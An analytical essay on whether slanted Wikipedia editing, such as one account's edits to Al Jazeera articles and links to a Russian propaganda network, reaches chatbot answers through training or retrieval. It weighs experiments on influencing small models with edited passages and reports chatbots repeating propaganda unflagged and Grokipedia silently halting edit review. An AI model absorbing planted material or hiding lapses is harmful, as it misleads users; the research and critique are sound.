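On May 28, 2026, Rindsberg made a more detailed case in The Cipher Brief with Toby Dershowitz, a senior adviser at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American national security research institute. Their article, *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives*, argues that Al Jazeera is an arm of the Qatari state but that Wikipedia presents it as an independent news organisation. It says that Google, ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity all draw on Wikipedia when asked what Al Jazeera is.

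Most of the evidence concerns one account, Cinaroot. Dershowitz and Rindsberg attribute to it more than 40% of the current text of the article on Al Jazeera Media Network, the parent company, and more than 27% of the article on Al Jazeera English. They also attribute to it 68.2% of "Al Jazeera effect", an article on the idea that the network helped to democratise Arab media. Cinaroot had made 71 of that page's 83 edits since the start of the year.

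They do not explain how they measured these shares. The usual tool, XTools, uses an algorithm called WikiWho, which reads an article's saved versions from oldest to newest and credits each piece of surviving text to the account that first added it. An editor's share is the length of the text credited to them divided by the length of the whole article.

A share of this kind can rise without the editor writing anything. Suppose an editor wrote 400 words of a 1,000-word article, and then deletes 300 words by other people:

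400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% before the deletion, and 400 ÷ 700 ≈ 57% after it

A high share does not show that an article is slanted either. Many good Wikipedia articles have one main author, and a volunteer who wrote most of a careful, balanced article would have an equally high share. A high share shows that one person had the opportunity to slant a page, but finding out whether they did requires examining the edits.

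Dershowitz and Rindsberg describe several edits by the account Cinaroot to Wikipedia articles about Al Jazeera. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt demanded the network's closure as a condition for restoring relations with Qatar. In October 2023 Cinaroot moved this from the introduction of the article on the Arabic channel to a section on controversies, and replaced it with favourable language about the network's journalism. The next month the account removed the names of senior Qatari figures, including a chairman from the ruling Al Thani family, from the introduction to the parent company's article. In June 2024 it removed the "state media" label from Al Jazeera English, arguing that partial government funding did not justify it. When another editor called the network "essentially state media" in September 2025, Cinaroot undid the change. In one day in January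 2026, the account deleted 39,544 bytes about the network's funding, governance and editorial policy.

These edits are better evidence of slant than the edit totals of 2024, because nearly all of them favour Al Jazeera and anyone can look them up in the articles' public histories. Some of the examples are weaker than Dershowitz and Rindsberg suggest. They complain that Cinaroot narrowed a passage about the US foreign-agent ruling to cover only AJ+, Al Jazeera's digital outlet for American audiences, but by their own account AJ+ is the outlet that the Justice Department ordered to register. The edit was misleading only if it also dropped the department's finding that Qatar controls and funds the whole network. They also say that editors softened the phrase "primarily funded by Qatar", but they quote the current Wikipedia article as saying that Al Jazeera is "primarily funded by the government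 of Qatar". Their estimate that the 39,544 deleted bytes equal roughly 6,500 words is too high if, as is usual on Wikipedia, some of the deleted text was footnotes and formatting code.

Nobody has shown who runs the Cinaroot account. Dershowitz and Rindsberg acknowledge that no public evidence links it directly to Qatar or Al Jazeera, but they call the inference of a link "strong". They point out that its owner registered it shortly before the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, then stopped editing for nine months, and that the owner paid $37 for an academic paper to cite. A committed volunteer could have done all of this. Dershowitz and Rindsberg also cite a January 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, which found that the public relations firm Portland Communications had arranged covert edits for clients linked to Qatar. That finding makes paid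 editing for Qatari interests plausible in general, but it doesn't connect Cinaroot to such editing.

The article gives less evidence about chatbots. It quotes no answers from ChatGPT or Perplexity and compares none from before and after an edit, so it again infers the effect from the fact that chatbots are known to use Wikipedia. Timing also limits which edits could have reached chatbots through training. The Wikipedia file used for Olmo 3 was made seven months before Cinaroot began editing the Al Jazeera pages in late October 2023. Retrieval is a more likely route than training for the 2026 edits to reach chatbots.

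This case would be good to test because the edits have exact dates and some of the wording is distinctive. For instance, the "Al Jazeera effect" article credits the network with an "unprecedented margin of freedom", a phrase from the $37 paper. If a chatbot began using that phrase soon after it appeared on Wikipedia, and cited the page, that would be fairly convincing evidence that the edit had influenced its answer.

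Wikipedia's volunteers objected to a different part of the article. Dershowitz and Rindsberg write that Reporters Without Borders ranks Qatar "among the world's least free for journalism". In *Who won a 14th century battle*, a Signpost column from June 2026, Bri and Kolbe reported that the group's yearly press freedom index put Qatar at number 75, in the top half, and Israel at 116. They concluded that Dershowitz and Rindsberg have "their own agendas and blind spots". On those figures the claim about Qatar is wrong, but Israel's rank has no bearing on whether Wikipedia describes Al Jazeera fairly. The error about Qatar is in the background to the case and doesn't affect the evidence about Cinaroot's edits, which Bri and Kolbe themselves wrote "may well be worth studying".

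FDD's page of articles about Wikipedia lists a follow-up by Rindsberg and Dershowitz, dated October 8, 2026, and headlined "Wikipedia's Main Al Jazeera Editor Goes Dark". The editor's silence does not show who was behind the account, since a paid agent or a volunteer who disliked the attention might stop editing after being exposed.

### The safeguards that Dershowitz and Rindsberg propose

Jimmy Wales argued on Lawfare's podcast in December 2025 that Wikipedia's design protects it from one common form of manipulation. He said that 10,000 bots can "flood the zone" with similar messages on social media, but that this does not work on Wikipedia. His point about bots is fair, but it does not cover the Al Jazeera case, in which one account patiently made the edits and gave reasons for many of them.

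Dershowitz and Rindsberg propose four changes aimed at accounts like that:

- Editors who make more than a set number of substantive changes to articles on state-funded media would have to prove their identity to the Wikimedia Foundation, which would keep it private.
- A review would start automatically when one editor had written more than a set share of a politically sensitive article, such as 40%.
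- An editor who removed material on procedural grounds would have to link to an agreement on the talk page.
- Wikipedia would enforce its rules on paid editing against accounts whose behaviour looked paid, and not only against those that declare a client.

The identity check would make it harder for a government to run an account secretly. It would also create a record of who edits articles about state broadcasters, and people living under the governments concerned might stop editing if they feared a leak. The automatic review is cheaper and less intrusive, but an operator could avoid it by dividing the work between accounts. With a 40% threshold, it would also have missed the Al Jazeera English article. Requiring agreement before a removal would have slowed Cinaroot down in January 2026, but it would also protect slanted text that someone else had added first. The last proposal depends on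 distinguishing a paid editor from an obsessive one by behaviour alone, which Dershowitz and Rindsberg could not do with confidence for Cinaroot.

All four would change Wikipedia, not how AI companies use it. ADL, by contrast, had asked the companies to give less weight to Wikipedia's articles on certain subjects, which they could do without the agreement of Wikipedia's editors.

### The argument reaches Washington and Tel Aviv

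By August 2025, Republicans in Congress had taken up the complaints about Wikipedia. According to The Signpost, James Comer, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chaired its subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the Foundation to announce an investigation. They cited "multiple studies and reports" of efforts to use Wikipedia for propaganda. Pirate Wires claims its reporting prompted the inquiry. That reporting may have contributed, but Comer and Mace also relied on others' work, including the ADL's report.

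In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz sent the Foundation a separate letter about ideological bias. The same month, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that Wikipedia was hopelessly biased and that AI developers still trusted it as a source of training data. This was close to Rindsberg's argument, and Sacks had far more influence over AI policy than Rindsberg did.

Molly White replied to such complaints that nobody makes AI companies train on Wikipedia. Companies do choose their training data, and at least two projects have left Wikipedia out. Her point is relevant to who should fix the problem, because an AI company that considers Wikipedia slanted can drop it, reduce its weight or add other sources. Chatbots could still repeat the slant in the meantime, and a company that dropped Wikipedia would still train on some copies and paraphrases of it.

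Researchers in Israel have treated the matter as a national security issue. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, published *The English Wikipedia as an Arena of the Anti-Israeli Struggle* in November 2025. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate supported the study. The Israeli government is a party to the dispute that the study describes, though its support does not make the findings wrong.

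INSS's paper *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning*, published in September 2026, describes Wikipedia as one of the main knowledge infrastructures for AI systems and one of the sources that ChatGPT cites most often. The word "poisoning" recalls data poisoning, the security term for planting harmful material in a model's training data. In May, The Signpost had described an earlier article that presented knowledge poisoning as a form of "soft terrorism".

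The evidence does not fully support the poisoning label. In a data-poisoning experiment, researchers plant known text and measure how the model changes. Frequent citation shows that ChatGPT uses Wikipedia, but an answer can cite an article for a date or a place name without repeating any of its slanted sentences.

### Grokipedia, the attempt to replace Wikipedia

Musk's xAI tried a more radical remedy in October 2025, when it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and maintains. If small groups of volunteers control Wikipedia's contested pages, an encyclopedia without volunteer editors avoids that problem, but it also gives one company control over every page through the model it trains and the instructions it writes. Many of Grokipedia's first entries also carried a notice that their text came from Wikipedia.

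*Wikipedia Founder Sees No Threat From Musk's Grokipedia* (Sen and Strumpf, 2026) reports that Wales called Grokipedia a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia and pointed to the errors that language models make. Wales has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Grokipedia soon had trouble with the more basic task of reviewing corrections suggested by readers. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reported on August 5 that the system had stopped these reviews four months earlier without any announcement.

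Wikipedia's disputes are slow and sometimes unfair, but they are public, and Rindsberg could reconstruct Cinaroot's edits because Wikipedia keeps every version of a page. In a discussion hosted by Lawfare, DiResta asked whether Grokipedia's text is entering training data and search results. If it is, Grokipedia's mistakes can reach chatbots in the same two ways as Wikipedia's, and readers have been unable to get those mistakes corrected since April.

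## What tests show about whether the slant carries over

Researchers have run a few controlled experiments with small language models to test whether slanted text changes a model's output. For commercial chatbots, most of the evidence is correlations and citation counts.

### Sentiment in Wikipedia and in OpenAI's embeddings

In June 2024, two months before Rindsberg's first Pirate Wires article on Wikipedia, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), which looked for the same slant in Wikipedia and in an OpenAI product. Rozado searched a 2022 copy of English Wikipedia for paragraphs mentioning 1,628 political terms, mostly names of politicians, journalists and news outlets. He then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate up to about 200 mentions of each term as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

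Right-leaning names had lower average ratings than left-leaning ones among recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors, journalists and news outlets, and among Western prime ministers. Rozado called the tendency "mild to moderate". The difference was negligible for British MPs and absent for American think tanks.

Bayer (2024), in a Signpost review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, credited Rozado with taking most of the lists from outside sources, which left little room for cherry-picking. But Rozado had not compared GPT-3.5's ratings with human ratings. Rozado checked that the method gave sensible results for uncontroversial terms such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", but a politically biased rater could pass that check. In one example Bayer reproduces, GPT-3.5 rated a mention of the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut,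 as negative, apparently because the paragraph described a union's clashes with the institute. A neutral encyclopedia might well report such clashes.

Bayer also questioned Rozado's standard of fairness. Rozado treated equal sentiment towards left and right as neutral, whereas Wikipedia requires editors to follow the balance of views in reliable sources. If those sources write more harshly about Republicans, an article that follows Wikipedia's rule can still fail Rozado's test.

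For the second half of the study, Rozado used embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Rozado trained one set of embeddings on Wikipedia alone and obtained another from OpenAI. In each set, Rozado measured how close political terms were to 878 positive and 878 negative words, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The associations in the two sets had a "mild-to-moderate" correlation. In City Journal, Rozado described the evidence as preliminary and the similarity between the two sets as slight.

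Rozado reasonably rules out the possibility that OpenAI's models had influenced Wikipedia, because the copy dated from 2022, but acknowledges that a hidden variable could have influenced both. The press is an obvious candidate, since Wikipedia's editors cite news reports and OpenAI's models probably train on them. Suppose that Wikipedia's associations correlate with the press's at 0.6, and that OpenAI's do too. In a simple linear model where Wikipedia has no influence on OpenAI at all, the two would still correlate:

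0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

So one would expect a moderate correlation whether or not the slant passes through Wikipedia. The embedding model is also a separate product that developers use for tasks such as search, and it does not write ChatGPT's answers.

### Further training on slanted text

An older experiment showed that the political slant of training text can change a model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, and trained copies of each further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then gave every copy the political compass test, which turns reactions to 62 statements into social and economic scores, each between −10 and 10.

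The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on, whether left or right. Most shifts were small, though left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a 20-point scale. News text changed that score by an average of 0.64 points, about 3% of the range. Training on more data for longer did not push the scores to the extremes.

The copies differed only in their extra training text, so that text must have caused the differences in their behavior. The news figure is probably a better guide to Wikipedia's effect than the Reddit figure, because Wikipedia reads more like news. It may still be too high, because Feng and colleagues chose text by its political leaning and trained the model on it last.

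*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) came closer to Rindsberg's question by using real Wikipedia edits. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, had made 125 edits on 115 pages, adding sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses its authors' ties to animal-welfare organisations. In a discussion of *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, an online summary of the study, a commenter defended such edits, saying they make articles more balanced. Slant includes the choice of facts, so the case is relevant even if every edit was true.

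In the first of the study's three parts, Brazilek and colleagues paired 36 of the edited passages on animal welfare with other passages from the same articles. The TrackStar method compared how each passage and each of 170 questions would change the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model in training. For the 80 questions on animal welfare, the edited passages made up 68% of the top five matches, against 50% expected by chance. For the 90 other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%.

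Next, the researchers trained the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and estimated how much worse the model's predictions would be without each one. They repeated this five times with the passages in different orders. Each time, the ten passages with the most influence on animal-welfare questions were all edited ones. Both results are close to what one would expect from any writing on the subject, since a passage about caged hens should help a model with questions about caged hens more than an unrelated passage would.

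For the last part, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the edits and another on the random passages. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
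| After training on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| After training on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's main figure, a 32% improvement, compares the two trained copies. Against the original model, the improvement is 29%:

(11.9 − 8.4) ÷ 11.9 ≈ 29%

The abstract describes the test text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes testing each copy on the same two sets of passages used for training. Part of the gain may therefore come from memorizing those passages. A model can also become better at predicting an argument without endorsing it, and Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot says in conversation. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of the group's framing from that of the subject, animal welfare, because it didn't include other writing on that subject.

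*Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports a more direct test of opinion. Researchers wrote matched passages about animal welfare that differed in one linguistic feature at a time, trained Llama 3.2 1B on each version, and tested its reasoning on separate questions. Several features strengthened the model's pro-animal-welfare reasoning. If assertion works better than description, as the title suggests, it could matter whether a Wikipedia article states a disputed claim as fact or attributes it to someone. But this test, too, used concentrated training on a small model.

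### From 236 passages to trillions of tokens

The edits made up half the passages in the small model's extra training. In pretraining they would be a tiny fraction of the text. If each of the 118 passages were 300 tokens long, they would total 35,400 tokens. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, that comes to about six tokens in every billion:

35,400 ÷ 5.93 trillion ≈ 0.000000006

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would survive in the largest models with only two to five times the dilution. They compare a model trained on 15 trillion tokens with one trained on 1 trillion, and assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and go through the text three times:

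15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

Those assumptions are generous for recent models. For Olmo 3, which made 0.7 of a pass over Wikipedia, the same formula gives about 21. A more serious problem is that the formula starts from gains measured after extra training on 236 passages, not after pretraining on a trillion tokens, so it does not describe how those gains would shrink.

Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports and press releases containing the same facts would reinforce the edits. Such coverage makes a large model more likely to learn the facts, but less likely to need Wikipedia to do so. Their experiments show that a small model can learn material from a few Wikipedia edits when training concentrates on them. Whether 125 edits noticeably change a model during pretraining is still unknown.

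### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

Retrieval avoids this dilution because a chatbot may read only a few pages before it answers. The most widely repeated figure for Wikipedia's share of those pages is 47.9%, which Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (June 2025) reported as Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's sources.

The number comes from a company that sells analysis of how brands appear in AI answers. Profound's *AI Platform Citation Patterns* (2025) explains that 47.9% is Wikipedia's share of citations to ChatGPT's ten most-cited sources. Its share of all ChatGPT citations was 7.8%, and the top ten together accounted for 16.3%:

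7.8 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 47.9%

In the same data, which covered August 2024 to June 2025, Wikipedia received 0.6% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. It was not among the ten sites Perplexity cited most. Semrush, a marketing-software company, later found that ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia fell sharply in mid-September 2025, although Wikipedia remained one of the two sites ChatGPT cited most.

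Three academic studies from 2026 differed in their questions, but all found that Wikipedia received between 3% and 5% of citations, less than Profound's figure for ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 3.6% of citations. Its share was 4.4% in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), a multilingual study, and it received 3.2% of ChatGPT's citations in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026).

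Counting answers instead of citations gives much higher percentages. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o mini with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of 11,000 questions, and that Google's AI Overviews did so for 28%. An answer with nine sources counts fully towards such a figure even if only one is Wikipedia. The questions also favoured Wikipedia, because they came from Natural Questions, a collection that Google built from searches for which Wikipedia ranked near the top. Ordinary Google results showed a Wikipedia page for 81% of the questions.

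A count of links can also understate how much an answer takes from a page. Huang and colleagues compared the answers with the text of the cited sources and found that Wikipedia was over-represented, while the systems made less use of the social media posts they cited. They also found that searching made GPT-4o mini use cautious words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often. On a disputed subject, an answer could therefore sound more certain than the pages it draws on, whatever their slant.

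Wikipedia appears to matter less when a user asks a chatbot to check a political claim. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), OpenAI's search-enabled models cited Wikipedia fairly rarely. Between 44% and 59% of their responses linked to the article in which PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had assessed the claim. The test used claims that PolitiFact had already checked, so an article always existed. Most questions about a politician or a war have no published fact-check, so a chatbot may rely more on an encyclopedia to answer them.

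### Links from a Russian propaganda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab with the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133.

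The researchers then tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. All four presented material from the network without warning users about it, even when the sources they listed included reports exposing the operation. This shows that propaganda can reach an answer through retrieval, but a chatbot may find a Pravda site without going through Wikipedia. DFRLab did not compare answers on subjects where Wikipedia linked to the network with those on subjects where it did not.

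A shortage of better pages could also explain some of these citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos discuss concerns about "data voids", subjects on which authoritative information is scarce and search systems may fall back on poor sources. If only the Pravda network made a claim about a minor battle, a search would find few other pages on the subject. There are thousands of news reports on Donald Trump and the Gaza war, so a slanted sentence in Wikipedia's articles on them should influence an answer less than one in an article on an obscure subject.

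### Answers about Iran in Persian

Two audits of answers about Iran show how hard it is to trace an answer to its source. In January 2026, ASL19's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* reported a pilot study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some models seemed to resist politically loaded questions, while others adopted the questioner's language and searched for sources that matched it. The researchers later found that the service they had used sent DeepSeek's and Mistral's searches to an outside search engine, Exa, so some of the behavior they had attributed to the models came from Exa's choice of pages.

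On August 14, Gazzetta and its partners repeated the audit with two tests. One tested five models with their own search systems, and the other tested those five and two more with Exa. In each test, every model answered 36 questions in Persian and 12 in English, twice, for a total of 1,152 answers across both tests. A Claude model scored the answers without being shown which model had written them, giving 1 for repeating the Iranian state's account, 2 for balance and 3 for challenging that account.

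When all seven models used Exa, their average scores were between 2.42 and 2.50. The five models tested with their own search systems averaged between 2.42 and 2.61. The wording of the question affected scores far more than the choice of model. Using the state's vocabulary instead of the opposition's changed the average score by 0.67 to 1.08 points when models used their own search, and by as much as 1.5 points with Exa.

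Wikipedia's role also varied by model. The English edition was Grok's largest source, and both the English and Persian editions were among Claude's main ones, but GPT relied mostly on international organisations, NGOs and academic work. Gemini searched the web for 21% of the Persian questions and 54% of the same questions in English. It answered the rest from its training data, so recent Wikipedia edits could not have reached those answers through retrieval.

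Only 88 of the 1,152 answers followed the state's account, and 63 of those came from questions that used the state's language. If pro-government editing had tilted chatbots' answers generally, one would expect a different pattern. But these results don't rule out damage to particular facts, because an answer could criticise the government and still omit a court sentence that editors had deleted from Wikipedia. An audit would have to check answers for the deleted facts to detect such omissions.

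### Post-training as a rival explanation

Chatbots may lean left for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research that found left-leaning tendencies in most AI search systems. Rozado reports that models show no strong ideology on political tests right after pretraining, but show clear preferences after post-training. If Wikipedia were the main cause, those preferences should already be visible before post-training.

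A model that has only been pretrained continues text and may not answer a question coherently, so its lack of a clear position could be a failure of the test, as Rozado acknowledges. Feng and colleagues did find political leanings in models without chatbot training, using tests designed for such models. They found that BERT models were more socially conservative than GPT models and suggested that the books in BERT's training data might partly explain the gap. They also thought that human feedback might have contributed to the leanings of some later GPT models.

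Post-training could also bring out associations that a model learned from Wikipedia and the press, so both explanations could be partly true. A developer could separate them by pretraining one model with Wikipedia and one without, giving both the same post-training, and comparing their answers. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Brazilek and colleagues tested whether the effects they measured would remain after chatbot training.

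Post-training explains a general political leaning better than it explains a specific factual gap. Raters can teach a model to sound sympathetic to one side on many subjects, but they are unlikely to make it lose a single fact, such as one Iranian official's conviction. Rindsberg's complaints about deleted facts therefore need a different test from complaints that chatbots lean left.

### The origin of COVID-19

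Silent Lunch's questions to three chatbots about the origin of COVID-19 illustrate these difficulties. The newsletter's writer first assumed that Rindsberg was complaining about an old version of Wikipedia's article, but found that the complaint applied to the current one. The writer objected that the FBI and the US Department of Energy had favoured a lab leak in their assessments.

Researchers could remove Wikipedia's article and its copies from the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3, train the model again, and check whether it favours a natural origin. Retraining would be expensive, and paraphrases of the article elsewhere in the data would be hard to find.

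Retrieval is easier to examine. In the Silent Lunch trial, Gemini cited Wikipedia, while Grok, the least certain of the three, did not use it. But the trial reports only one initial answer from each chatbot, so the difference between Grok and the others could be chance. When Gazzetta repeated identical questions, 4% to 21% of them received a different score the second time, depending on the model and search system. Gemini's statement that the evidence "strongly favors" a natural origin is also a common phrase in the scientific debate, so it doesn't show that Gemini took the wording from the Wikipedia article.

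The writer advises users to begin their questions by telling chatbots to avoid Wikipedia. A researcher could test that advice by asking Gemini the same question a hundred times with Wikipedia available and a hundred times with it blocked. If the two sets of answers differed, Wikipedia would be influencing them, though perhaps through its facts rather than its slant. To isolate the slant, the researcher could give a model two versions of a Wikipedia article with the same facts but different wording, and see whether its answers followed the wording.
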